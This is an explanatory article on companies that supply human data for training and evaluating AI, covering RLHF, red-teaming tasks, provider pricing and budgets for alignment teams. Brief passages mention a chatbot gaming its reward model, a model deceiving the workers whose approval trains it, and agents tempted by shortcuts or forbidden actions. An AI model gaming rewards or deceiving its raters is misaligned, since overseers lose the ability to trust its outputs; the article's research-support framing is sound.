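# Human-data providers and alignment research

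## What human data is and who supplies it

Human data is text, judgments, demonstrations or tests that people produce for training or evaluating an AI system. Much of the manner users recognize in a chatbot comes from this data. People wrote sample answers, other people marked which of two answers was better, and engineers adjusted the model to match. Human-data providers are the companies that sell this work, such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor. The workers are usually independent contractors, and research papers also call them labelers, annotators, raters or crowdworkers.

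AI developers that want better products buy most human-data services. Alignment teams, the researchers who work on making AI systems act as people intend, buy them too. Some of these teams belong to the big developers, others to universities or nonprofits, and their requests can be unusual. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization concerned with risks from AI, listed several in a review from about 2022: judging the quality of a critique of an argument, splitting a hard question into easier ones, examining the output of tools that interpret neural networks, and finding ways to make a model behave badly.

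### From a question to a changed model

Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot accepts false premises in questions. When a user asks, "Since the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, how wide must it be?", the chatbot offers a width. The researcher wants to know whether a few thousand human-made examples would fix this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists this weakness among the simple mistakes of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT.

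The work starts with written instructions that a stranger can follow. They explain what counts as a false premise, what a good reply looks like, and how to handle awkward cases, such as a question about a novel in which the Great Wall really is visible from the Moon. A provider then picks workers, often after a test, and gives each a batch of prompts. One worker gets a question that wrongly assumes the wall is visible from the Moon and writes a reply that corrects the mistake. A second worker or a supervisor checks the reply against the instructions and accepts it, sends it back or rejects it. If two careful people disagree about the same item, the instructions may well be at fault, and the researcher rewrites them.

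Accepted items go into a dataset, a file in which each row holds a prompt, a reply and usually some notes on who wrote it and when. The researcher uses most rows for training, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make replies like the worker's more probable. The researcher holds back the rest, asks the model those questions before and after training, and counts how often it catches the mistake. In an evaluation project, the researcher only tests the model and does not train it.

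Workers may see only a small part of this chain. A content marketer who had lost work to ChatGPT described her part, under the pseudonym Katya, in 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). On a Mercor project, she joined several hundred people who made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or why. The project stopped after two days.

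The OpenAI alignment team behind InstructGPT worked much more closely with its workers. It hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a general freelance marketplace. Ouyang and colleagues report that the team chose them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room.

### RLHF in three steps

That team was collecting data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the outputs that people would probably prefer. RLHF became the standard use of human data in language models.

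It begins with demonstrations, in which a worker receives a prompt and writes the response the model should have given. For the Great Wall question, the worker might write: "Nobody can see the wall from the Moon with the naked eye. Most of it is only a few meters wide, far too narrow to make out at that distance." Engineers then train the model to imitate these responses. InstructGPT's demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts.

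Workers next supply preference judgments. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a worker decides which is best. Response A might read, "The wall isn't visible from the Moon." Response B might read, "It must be about 100 kilometers wide." The worker picks A, even though it is curt and leaves out the real width. Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, so a model can learn from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. Developers collect comparisons, he explains, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. OpenAI's workers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

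The third step replaces the worker with a prediction. A reward model is a second model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward r. Engineers train it on the workers' comparisons, using this rule for the probability that a worker prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted chance that a worker picks A is about 77 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the chatbot toward answers that score well. No worker needs to look at these answers. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in this stage without any human labels.

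A reward model is trained only on the kinds of answer that workers compared, so a chatbot trained heavily enough to raise its scores can start to produce poorly written text that still scores well. OpenAI therefore reduced the score by a penalty that grew as the chatbot's choice of words moved away from that of the model trained on demonstrations.

Workers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time. But these preferences belonged to a few dozen contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to that group's preferences, not to any broader notion of human values. Reward models trained on some workers' choices predicted other workers'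 choices correctly 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the workers they were trained on. This suggests that people hired through the same channels tend to agree, but it is weaker evidence of agreement among everyone else.

Developers have since found substitutes for part of this labor. A program can check answers in mathematics, and another AI model can often replace the human judge. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data, and that much of the remaining demand is for prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

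### The tasks providers handle

Human data includes other types besides demonstrations and preference judgments. The third column of the table gives typical uses for an alignment team, but a commercial buyer might order the same task to improve a product.

| Task | What the worker does | What an alignment team would want it for |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling | Sorts existing texts, images or conversations into categories | Counting how often a behavior occurs; training a filter that catches it |
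| Demonstrations | Writes or performs the behavior a model should learn | Teaching a behavior the model seldom shows by itself, such as correcting the user |
| Preference judgments | Decides which of two or more outputs is better | Training a reward model; studying when human judges fall for a flattering or false answer |
| Rubrics | Writes a list of criteria by which an answer is scored | Turning a vague aim such as honesty into points that different graders can apply alike |
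| Red teaming | Searches deliberately for inputs that make a model fail or misbehave | Finding dangerous failures before users do; collecting examples to train against |
| Expert questions | Writes hard questions from a professional field, with checked answers | Measuring hazardous knowledge; testing supervision where a layperson cannot see the error |
| Human comparison scores | Does the same task as the model under the same conditions | Learning whether a model's score lies above or below that of skilled people |
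| Training environments | Helps build a simulated workplace or task with an automatic score | Watching what an AI agent does when a shortcut or a forbidden action is within reach |

Rubrics and training environments are newer kinds of human data, and both exist because computers can't check some work automatically. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can learn programming by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网, AI companies responded by paying professionals to write long, strict lists of what good work contains, which serve as the tests.

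A training environment combines such a scoring method with a simulated workplace, including files, email and software, where an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) can practice. The score can be used to test the agent or to reward it during training. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) treats the two uses together for this reason, and notes that most tests of agents are now meant to be graded automatically. The double use is a drawback for alignment teams because once a developer has trained an agent on an environment, a good score there is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave elsewhere.

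### How the supply changed

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in late 2005 as a website where "requesters" posted small tasks and approved workers did them for small payments. Typical tasks were image tagging, transcription and surveys (TechRadar, *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*). Kauffman (2026), who worked on the site full time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers signed up in total. Amazon closed the site on September 30, 2026.

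Microtasks suit questions that almost anyone can answer in seconds. Training language models required people who could write well and catch a subtle error or a joke. Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020 after a decade at Twitter, Google and Facebook, argued for using such people by auditing a Google dataset that sorted Reddit posts by emotion. Contrary Research, an investor-run publisher of company profiles, reports that Google had sent the posts to workers in India, and that Surge's own staff, who knew American internet slang, judged 30 percent of the labels badly wrong. Surge sold labeling services, so it had a commercial interest in finding errors.

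Managed services took over much of this market between about 2020 and 2023. The provider recruits and supervises the workers and delivers finished data, so researchers don't have to run a crowd themselves. Alignment researchers were early customers. On Surge AI's sales page, *Data Labeling for Large Language Models*, the researcher Ethan Perez compares collecting human data through Surge to "launching a job on a cluster", the routine task of sending a program to a group of computers. A testimonial on a sales page is weak evidence of quality, but this one does illustrate that researchers were paying to avoid managing workers.

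From 2024, demand shifted toward professionals. Expert networks recruit people with credentials, such as lawyers, doctors and bankers, and assign them to AI developers' projects. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, says these experts usually review AI-written text, show how they approach a problem, and evaluate answers. Providers also developed training environments during this period. Surge had set up an internal organization to build them by September 2025, and by August 2026 it marketed them as its biggest product.

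### The main firms in late 2026

Upwork and Prolific are marketplaces, where the buyer finds and manages individual workers and the platform takes a fee. Upwork lists freelancers in many trades. Prolific built its business on academic surveys and experiments, and Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* names it as one of the smaller alternatives to Scale AI.

Surge AI and Scale AI are the best-known managed services. Surge draws on more than a million workers through a subsidiary called Data Annotation. Scale, founded in 2016, ran separate worker platforms for images and for language. According to Contrary Research, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025 and hired away its chief executive, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read deSouza's appointment as a turn toward corporate customers.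 In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that refines models for AI labs, though it says it is still investing in that business. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team works for, even though both had reportedly ended their contracts.

Mercor, Turing, Handshake and micro1 are expert networks, and the first three started in recruiting. Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform. Turing, founded in 2018, matched companies with software engineers until OpenAI hired it in 2022 to help train a model that writes code. Handshake began connecting students with employers in 2014 and supplying human data in 2025. The fourth company, micro1, was founded in 2022.

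Most of Mercor's network is idle at any moment. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, describes a network of more than five million experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 people on a given day, while 凤凰网 gives the same figure for a week.

The types also overlap. Contrary Research groups Surge with the four expert networks because Surge recruits credentialed people too. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating business software for agents to practice on. A few newer firms, such as Mechanize and Prime Intellect, build environments but have never run a labeling business.

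### How alignment work can differ from ordinary orders

Much alignment work looks like any other order to a data provider. RLHF spread from an alignment team to commercial chatbots, and Surge's sales page lists "Alignment and Safety" between model evaluation and tool use. Still, 80,000 Hours thought the work that makes present systems safe and useful would probably differ a fair amount from what much more powerful systems will need, and some differences already appear in practice.

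Alignment researchers often want labels for concepts that nobody has defined precisely. OpenAI's team at first asked workers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because workers had to guess how someone would later use the text. Workers instead marked narrower things, such as sexual content, violent content or insults to a protected group. They could answer these questions, but the labels measured something slightly different from harm. A commercial buyer who wants to know whether an invoice total is right seldom has to make that compromise.

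Research orders also tend to be small, which gives providers a reason to put them last. Lambert writes that vendors favor customers with large budgets, influential names, or the promise of future revenue. A well-known safety team may therefore get faster and better service on a small order than an unknown graduate student would.

Researchers' plans also change. If an experiment fails in its first week, they may need new instructions, different workers or no further data. Providers schedule their workforce weeks or months ahead, and according to Lambert, postponing a collection does not always work. The goal can also change within one project. OpenAI's workers prioritized helpfulness to the user when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they judged the final models.

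A company that sells a writing assistant can accept occasional failures if the average output is good. An alignment team may care about the one conversation in 10,000 in which the model helps with something terrible, and a random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss a failure that rare about nine times in ten. Ouyang and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their workers checked outputs for many faults, including harmful advice and encouragement of violence, but several of the faults were too rare for the team to tell whether the new models were any better than the old. More labels of the same kind would have helped only slowly, and it is quicker to pay people to look for such failures.

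## How the providers earn their money and what the work costs

A bill for human data covers the worker's pay and the provider's fee for finding, supervising and paying that worker. The pay largely determines who will take the job. The fee covers management, which some research teams may need badly and others could do without. Some providers let the buyer calculate the split almost to the dollar, while others keep it secret.

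The previous section counted Prolific among the marketplaces, but unlike Upwork, it runs a participant panel, a standing pool of people who have signed up to take part in studies.

| Model | Who finds the workers | Who manages them | Who answers for bad work | What the buyer can see of their pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace (Upwork) | The buyer, from applications and suggested shortlists | The buyer | The freelancer; Upwork helps with disputes | The agreed rate, before a fee of up to 15 percent |
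| Participant panel (Prolific) | Prolific, using filters the buyer chooses | The buyer | The participant, whose submission the buyer can reject | All of it, because the buyer sets it |
| Managed service (Surge AI, Scale AI) | The provider | The provider | The provider, as far as the contract goes | Job advertisements at most |
| Expert network (Mercor, Handshake, micro1) | The provider | The provider, the buyer or both | Whoever the contract names | Little, unless the provider discloses it |

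Upwork and Prolific publish their rules. Managed services and expert networks negotiate in private, so their rows are partly inferred from how the firms operate.

### Hiring on a marketplace

Suppose a researcher hires a freelance chemist on Upwork at $100 an hour. Upwork's *Flexible pricing that scales with your business* lists a 5 percent client fee on the free Basic plan, so the researcher pays $105. Upwork also charges the freelancer a fee of 0 to 15 percent, which is fixed when the contract begins. At 10 percent, the chemist keeps $90 and Upwork gets $15, or about 14 percent of what the researcher pays.

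Upwork's client fee varies. The help center gives it as "up to 7.99%", or 3 percent for US clients who pay from a bank account. Depending on the combination of fees, a freelancer receives between 79 and 97 percent of what a Basic client pays. The fee is higher on the Business Plus plan. Upwork's *Business Plus Fees for clients* lists it as 10 percent, or 8 percent for some US clients.

Basic clients also pay Upwork between $0.99 and $14.99 to open each contract. The fee is negligible on one long job, but research often needs many people for a short time. Upwork charges it for every freelancer hired and doesn't refund it even when the client wins a dispute. If a team tries out 30 people on a $20 task, it spends $600 on the work and up to about $450 on contract fees.

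Upwork kept a larger share in the third quarter of 2026 than in the chemist example. Upwork (2026) reported $186 million of revenue on $914 million of work, or about 20 percent. These figures include its more expensive plans and its services for large companies, which probably explain most of the difference.

For this money, the client gets identity checks, payment handling and escrow, which means Upwork holds the client's money until the client approves the work. The client still has to write the job post, choose among applicants, explain the task and review the results. If the freelancer follows bad instructions, the client owes payment for the bad data that results.

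### Buying answers from a panel

Prolific charges a percentage on top of what participants earn, and participants receive their full reward. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, the fee is 42.857 percent for companies and 33.3 percent for universities and nonprofits. If participants earn $70, a company pays $100 in total, 30 percent of which is the fee, and a university pays about $93.

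Prolific gives the discount only to accounts with an institutional email address, not a Gmail or Outlook one. An independent alignment researcher may therefore pay the same rate as a corporation, which adds about $950 on $10,000 of rewards.

Prolific requires rewards of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. At $12 an hour, a study in which 400 people each spend 15 minutes comparing chatbot answers costs $1,200 in rewards, and a university would pay $1,600 in total. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* advises paying more for people with coding experience or advanced degrees but doesn't give a figure.

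The buyer approves submissions and can reject careless ones, such as those from people who fail attention checks. The buyer pays nothing for people who abandon a study or run out of time. Ready-made filters are also free, and Prolific has more than 300. A team that writes its own screening questions pays a little for each person who doesn't qualify, so searching for rare kinds of people gets expensive.

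Prolific requires no contract or subscription. A researcher adds money to an account, publishes the study and can have responses within hours. Prolific also sells a managed service with trained participants and a project team, priced by quote.

### Handing the job to a managed service

Surge AI charges by the project and publishes no prices. Contrary Research reports that Surge charges from 50 percent more than its competitors to ten times as much, which is too wide a range to use for budgeting. Surge aims its sales at the data scientists who will use the data, hoping they'll notice the quality and persuade their employers to pay for it.

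Part of the premium probably goes to the workers. In August 2026 Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Contrary Research says that most labeling competitors pay workers in poorer countries about $5 an hour. If so, Surge's generalists cost five to ten times as much, which alone could explain a large price difference. The comparison doesn't apply to expert networks, which also recruit highly paid professionals.

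An advertised hourly rate is a weak guide to what workers earn in a month, because it leaves out how many hours are available. It is also a weak guide to what the buyer pays. Data Annotation, for example, has disclosed nothing about its finances, so a buyer can't tell whether a specialist paid $100 an hour costs $130 or $300.

Applicants to Surge must pass tests that resemble the real work. Surge then monitors their performance with hidden quizzes, manual review and software. Because the workers are contractors, Surge can add or drop them as projects grow and shrink, but lawsuits over worker status could remove this advantage.

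The revenue figures for Surge come mostly from journalists. Forbes put 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion, according to *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025). Reuters had earlier reported more than $1 billion a year, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives a figure of $1.4 billion for 2025. The 2025 figure deserves some caution because it implies growth of only about 17 percent in a year when rivals grew several times over.

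The size of the workforce is uncertain. The figure of more than a million is Chen's own count, while Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' finances, has put the number at about 50,000 experts. Both could be true if most of the million seldom work.

Chen started Surge with "a couple million" dollars of savings, and Contrary Research still listed no outside investment in August 2026. Surge had sought up to $1 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of more than $15 billion, and Sacra cites a later Bloomberg report of talks at $25 billion or more. A profitable company without investors is free to turn small customers away. It also circulates fewer financial documents, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about its margins.

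Scale AI had $870 million of revenue in 2024 and about four times as many employees as Surge. Just after Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale, Palazzolo and Weinberg drew attention to the fact that Surge had overtaken it, in *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*. Several of Scale's largest customers left after 2024, so that year's revenue is a poor guide to its size now.

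Scale still refines models for AI labs, but it also helps companies and governments deploy AI. Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* draws on dozens of Scale's deployments to advise public agencies on how much of a system to build and how much to buy. The work an alignment team might request from Scale, such as a few thousand careful judgments, is thus no longer the company's whole business.

### Mercor's accounts

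Mercor's finances are much better known, because the company has been raising money and reporters have seen its documents. The Information saw accounts showing $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

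Two Chinese-language accounts of that reporting, 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, and 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, report that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors and that its gross margin was 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. They share a source, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. 茄子 adds that the margin was about 27 percent in 2025, but wrongly describes the 70 percent growth as a comparison with the same months of the previous year.

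Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, which at Mercor are almost entirely contractors' pay. It differs from profit because Mercor must still use it to pay for its own staff, offices and computing. Foody says the company spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay a provider, and net revenue is what the provider keeps after paying its workers. If a lab pays Mercor $75,000 and Mercor pays $50,000 of that to lawyers, its gross revenue is $75,000 and its net revenue is $25,000. Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue is roughly $205 million net.

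Firms use different measures for their headline figures, so comparisons can be misleading. Upwork's reported revenue of $186 million for one quarter excludes most of the money that passes through to freelancers. Upwork handled about 50% more work in that quarter than Mercor billed in six months, yet its reported revenue was less than a third of Mercor's.

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, can also mislead because it multiplies a recent month by twelve. Mercor's reached $2 billion in June 2026, although the company had billed only $614 million in the six months to that point. According to 茄子, Mercor had forecast a rate of $2.8 billion for the end of the year. Sacra estimates that it was already $3 billion by the end of October.

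The other expert networks also report gross run rates. Contrary Research puts Handshake's human-data business at $1 billion in 2026. The rate at micro1 rose from $100 million to $500 million in the eight months to August 2026, after the company had raised only $41.6 million from investors. Recruiting experts and sending them to AI labs evidently doesn't take much capital. More competition ought to help buyers, but these figures don't show that prices have fallen.

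Mercor's markup has grown. If contractors' pay is its only direct cost, Mercor billed clients about $137 for every $100 of pay in 2025 and $149 in the second quarter of 2026. It expects its gross margin to reach 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. At 46 percent, it would bill $185 for every $100 of pay. The higher margin need not come from a higher markup on an hour of expert work, because Mercor also sells evaluations and training environments, some of which it can sell repeatedly without paying for the work again. But a team planning a study for 2027 can't count on two thirds of its money still going to workers.

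In November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round that valued it at $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation. The investors included Benchmark, General Catalyst, Nvidia and Salesforce. The round included an employee tender, in which staff sell some of their shares, so part of the $750 million may have gone to employees. Foody plans to spend the money on research, evaluations and environments, and on serving ordinary companies as well as AI labs.

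### A budget for 500 hours

Suppose an alignment team wants 500 hours of specialist work and expects to pay the specialists $100 an hour, within the range Data Annotation advertises. The pay comes to $50,000. If two thirds of the bill goes to the workers, the bill is $75,000 and the provider keeps $25,000, which is a third of the bill but half of the pay. People often mistakenly add only a third to the pay, which gives $66,667.

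The next table applies the other fees and margins to the same $50,000. The Mercor rows use company-wide averages, not prices Mercor has offered.

| Basis for the estimate | Bill for $50,000 of pay |
|---|---|
| Upwork, Basic plan, 5 percent client fee and 10 percent freelancer fee | $58,300 |
| Prolific, university or nonprofit | $66,700 |
| Mercor, average gross margin in 2025 | $68,500 |
| Prolific, company | $71,400 |
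| Mercor, two thirds of revenue to workers in 2026 | $75,000 |
| Mercor, gross margin forecast for 2027 | $92,600 |
| Surge AI | Unknown |

The researchers' time belongs on a separate line of the budget, because it won't appear on any provider's invoice. They have to write the instructions, run a pilot, answer questions and read a sample of the results. If that takes 100 hours and each hour costs their employer $100, it adds $10,000 and brings the total cost of the study to $85,000.

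Upwork takes more of the researchers' time because they must also find the specialists, interview them and chase late work. The Upwork bill is about $16,700 lower than the $75,000 estimate. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour, that saving covers 167 hours of management, or roughly four working weeks. If the team would spend longer than that, the expert network is cheaper. At $200 an hour, the saving covers only about two weeks.

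Bad data raises the cost per usable hour further. If a fifth of the work is unusable and the provider doesn't redo it, the team has paid $85,000 for 400 good hours, or $212.50 each, which is more than twice the hourly pay the budget started with.

Many alignment tasks don't need specialists. Generalists earning $25 to $50 an hour would cost $12,500 to $25,000 in pay for 500 hours, and the bill at Mercor's average split would be $18,750 to $37,500. The researchers' $10,000 might not fall at all, so it can be a third of the total on a cheap project, but skimping on it is a bad way to save money.

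### What the biggest customers mean for a small team

The biggest contracts are far larger than any alignment team's order. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, and Google's contract with Surge grew to more than $100 million a year. Kevin Zhang, an investor quoted by Benzinga, described a small client base willing to pay eight- or nine-figure sums. Most of these customers also buy from Surge's rivals, according to Contrary Research, and can move work to whoever delivers the best data.

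After a security breach in March 2026, Meta paused its work with Mercor, and 茄子 reported in July that the work had not resumed. Dina (2026) treated Meta as a lost customer in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. In *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, Hornstein also saw Mercor's concentration on a few AI labs as a risk.

The effect on small teams, including the priority their orders get, is mostly inferred. An order of $75,000 equals about half an hour of Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026. Google's annual contract with Surge would pay for more than 1,300 such orders. If a lab wants every available chemist in the same week that a small nonprofit needs some, the provider has a strong reason to serve the lab first. Lambert's remark that vendors favor large budgets is consistent with this.

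An alignment team inside a large lab is in a better position than an outside group. Its order may be equally small, but the provider has a strong reason to keep the lab happy, and the order may fit under a contract the lab has already signed. Outsiders therefore can't count on the excellent service that such a team reports.

However, Surge's contract with Google, worth $100 million a year, began with an unplanned two-hour call with one researcher. That experience gives Surge reason to be patient with researchers, especially those who might later work at a large lab or advise one.

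Mercor is also looking for customers beyond the American labs. It expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and its documents list three finance companies, Citi, Blue Owl and Ramp, as customers. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese AI developers. Having more mid-sized customers might lead Mercor to build a service that also suits small teams, or it might serve banks as well as AI labs ahead of them.

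Surge publishes neither prices nor a minimum order, but it might have an informal minimum because small orders leave little money for setup. At Mercor's average split, 50 hours of specialist work paid at $100 an hour produces a bill of $7,500, of which the provider keeps $2,500. From that it must find suitable people, test them, explain the task and handle the payments. A few days of a project manager's time could use it all up. A 500-hour order leaves ten times as much for a setup that may take little more effort.

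Pilots of this size are ordinary orders on marketplaces. Upwork's average active client accounted for $5,418 of work in its latest figures, and the $1,600 study on Prolific needs no negotiation.

Small teams may also pay more per hour, because they can't promise volume in exchange for a discount and they compete with much richer labs for the same doctors and programmers. A team can find out how much of its price is setup by asking for two quotes, one for 50 hours and one for 500.

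## Whether to use a provider

A team that can afford a provider may still do better without one. It can manage freelancers itself, give the work to its own staff or have an AI model produce the labels. Many projects use a mixture.

An outside provider saves the most time when the task is easy to explain and the team needs dozens of people soon. The provider already has a pool of tested workers and software for handing out the work, and the team has no salaries to pay once the project ends. But instructions and questions may have to pass through a project manager who doesn't know what the experiment is for.

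Freelancers suit a project whose instructions change every few days, because the researcher can talk directly to the person who misread them. But someone on the team has to recruit, pay and replace the freelancers, and often has to build the web page they work on. This is manageable with five freelancers but becomes a full-time job with fifty.

In-house staff learn the research over months and can make judgments that nobody has managed to write rules for. But the team has to pay them even in weeks when it has no experiments for them to work on, so hiring makes sense only for a team with steady work.

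An AI model can label thousands of items in an afternoon and follows revised instructions at once. But its errors tend to run in the same direction, so collecting more labels from it doesn't cancel them out. It also can't replace human participants in experiments about people, such as a study of whether a flattering chatbot fools its users.

### The proposal for an alignment-only company

In 2022 some people in AI safety thought alignment teams needed their own supplier of human data. 80,000 Hours relayed a suggestion by the alignment researcher Beth Barnes that somebody should found one, and the idea was among the winners of a project-ideas competition held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. Two recent graduates, L Rudolf L and Putz, spent about half the summer on it. In *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* (2022), they describe what they hoped such a company could do and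 why they dropped the plan.

One argument for the company was that alignment teams are few, and ordinary providers might not bother to meet their unusual needs, such as very capable workers for subtle judgments. Founders who knew the research could settle many small details without asking, and customers might trust a supplier that shared their aim of reducing the risk from AI. L Rudolf L and Putz also argued that a model that learns from workers' approval can gain by deceiving them. Customers can't easily tell whether a provider monitors seriously for deception, so they may not pay for the monitoring, but a company that cared about safety might do it anyway.

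They also imagined the company as a reserve for an emergency, when a lab might suddenly need a lot of careful human work. They were wary of building a company mainly for that purpose, because preparing for a hypothetical need gives little feedback on whether the preparation is any good.

To find out whether anyone wanted the service now, L Rudolf L and Putz interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of whom they chose because their work required human data. The interviews followed *The Mom Test*, a book that advises startup founders to ask questions so factual that even their own mothers couldn't give falsely encouraging answers. L Rudolf L and Putz first asked about the biggest obstacles in a researcher's work, without mentioning human data. Then they asked how much time datasets had taken, and what the researcher had been unable to do because of problems with Surge, Scale or Upwork.

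No lab described human data as a bottleneck it would go to great lengths to fix. Many researchers said they were instead short of talent, especially people who knew machine learning. Many also mentioned Surge, which seemed to offer a decent service that a newcomer would struggle to beat. An OpenAI researcher doubted that the proposed company could make a profit, since each project would need several full-time staff and total demand was probably small. Even if things went much better than expected, the two graduates foresaw a team of about ten people after five years, working on a handful of moderately big projects. They decided their time would be more useful elsewhere.

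Fifteen interviews is a small sample, and the interviews were not fully independent. Alignment researchers knew one another and traded opinions of Surge, so several people may have been repeating the same experience. L Rudolf L and Putz also paraphrase most of the remarks without naming the speaker. The interviewees already worked with human data and should have been the keenest customers, which makes their lack of urgency more telling. However, the sample probably missed researchers who had given up on such experiments because the data was too hard to get.

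The graduates were also deciding whether to spend years on a company, and a service can be well worth buying even if it isn't worth starting a company to provide it. In the comments, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman, likely customers whose research groups had been trying Surge, endorsed the graduates' decision not to start one, and the Future Fund took the idea off its list.

### What the data for WebGPT took

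A published paper supplements the interviews for one of the projects in the study. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting sources. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

Workers supplied 6,209 demonstrations, in which they researched and answered a question through a stripped-down browser. They also made 21,548 comparisons between two answers, each with its own references. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the whole collection took roughly 5,100 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

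OpenAI began with freelancers from Upwork and then turned to Surge to expand. Ten people from Upwork produced about a quarter of the data, and 46 from Surge produced the rest. The five most productive workers produced about half of the data. If their hours matched their share, each of them worked around 500 hours, while the other 51 averaged about 50. If one of the five had left, the team would have lost about a tenth of its data and a very experienced worker. The model also learned what a good answer looks like largely from these few people.

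The researchers did much of the management themselves. They built the interfaces, made an instruction video, wrote detailed guidelines, ran paid trials lasting a few hours and checked the trial work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons to check the workers' answers against their own. By the end, researchers and workers agreed 74 percent of the time and workers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which suggests the workers had learned the researchers' standards about as well as the task allowed.

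One person at OpenAI told L Rudolf L and Putz that about 60 percent of the WebGPT team's effort went into collecting data. The figure hardly changed when that person gave more weight to the time of more talented staff, so the work had not simply fallen to juniors. This is consistent with Nakano and colleagues' account, which credits the project's four leaders with running all the data collection. For four people, 60 percent would equal more than two researchers working on data collection full-time. The figure is one person's estimate, and nobody seems to have kept a log.

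The effort did produce a good model. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

The OpenAI staff whom L Rudolf L and Putz interviewed were generally pleased with Surge, but all had complaints. They found it hard to get highly competent workers for consistent amounts of time. They wished somebody at Surge had understood the project well enough to predict, for instance, which examples a researcher would find interesting. One researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than carrying it out. A minor complaint was that OpenAI couldn't see what the workers were paid.

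At least one person wanted a provider to take over as much as possible, including hiring and firing, building interfaces, checking quality and summarizing the findings. OpenAI had used Surge mostly to find workers, so it is unclear whether Surge could have done all this. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, commented on the study that the company does write instructions, build interfaces and run quality checks, and that it probably needed to explain this better.

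### Other teams' experience

Perez's and Bowman's groups, at New York University and Anthropic, had usually built their own interfaces and recruited undergraduates or workers on Upwork. They tried Surge over the summer of 2022 and seemed likely to keep using it. Perez wrote that working with Surge for a few months had changed his mind about the need for a new company.

Surge AI describes similar problems at Anthropic in a case study on its website. It says that finding suitable people was laborious, quality control was hard to build, and making labeling tools took time away from research. Surge sells a solution to these problems, so it has a reason to overstate them, but researchers described much the same problems to L Rudolf L and Putz.

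One researcher, whose team still struggled to get good feedback, said the team would pay about three times its current rate for much better feedback. The team used comparisons between pairs of answers because it didn't trust its workers to give reliable scores from 1 to 10, and it had abandoned many projects because it couldn't get good enough feedback. On a recent project, it had spent a month writing test examples, screening workers and adjusting instructions. The researcher guessed that an outside organization could have cut this to as little as a day. This is the strongest sign of unmet demand in the study, but the researcher had never worked with Surge.

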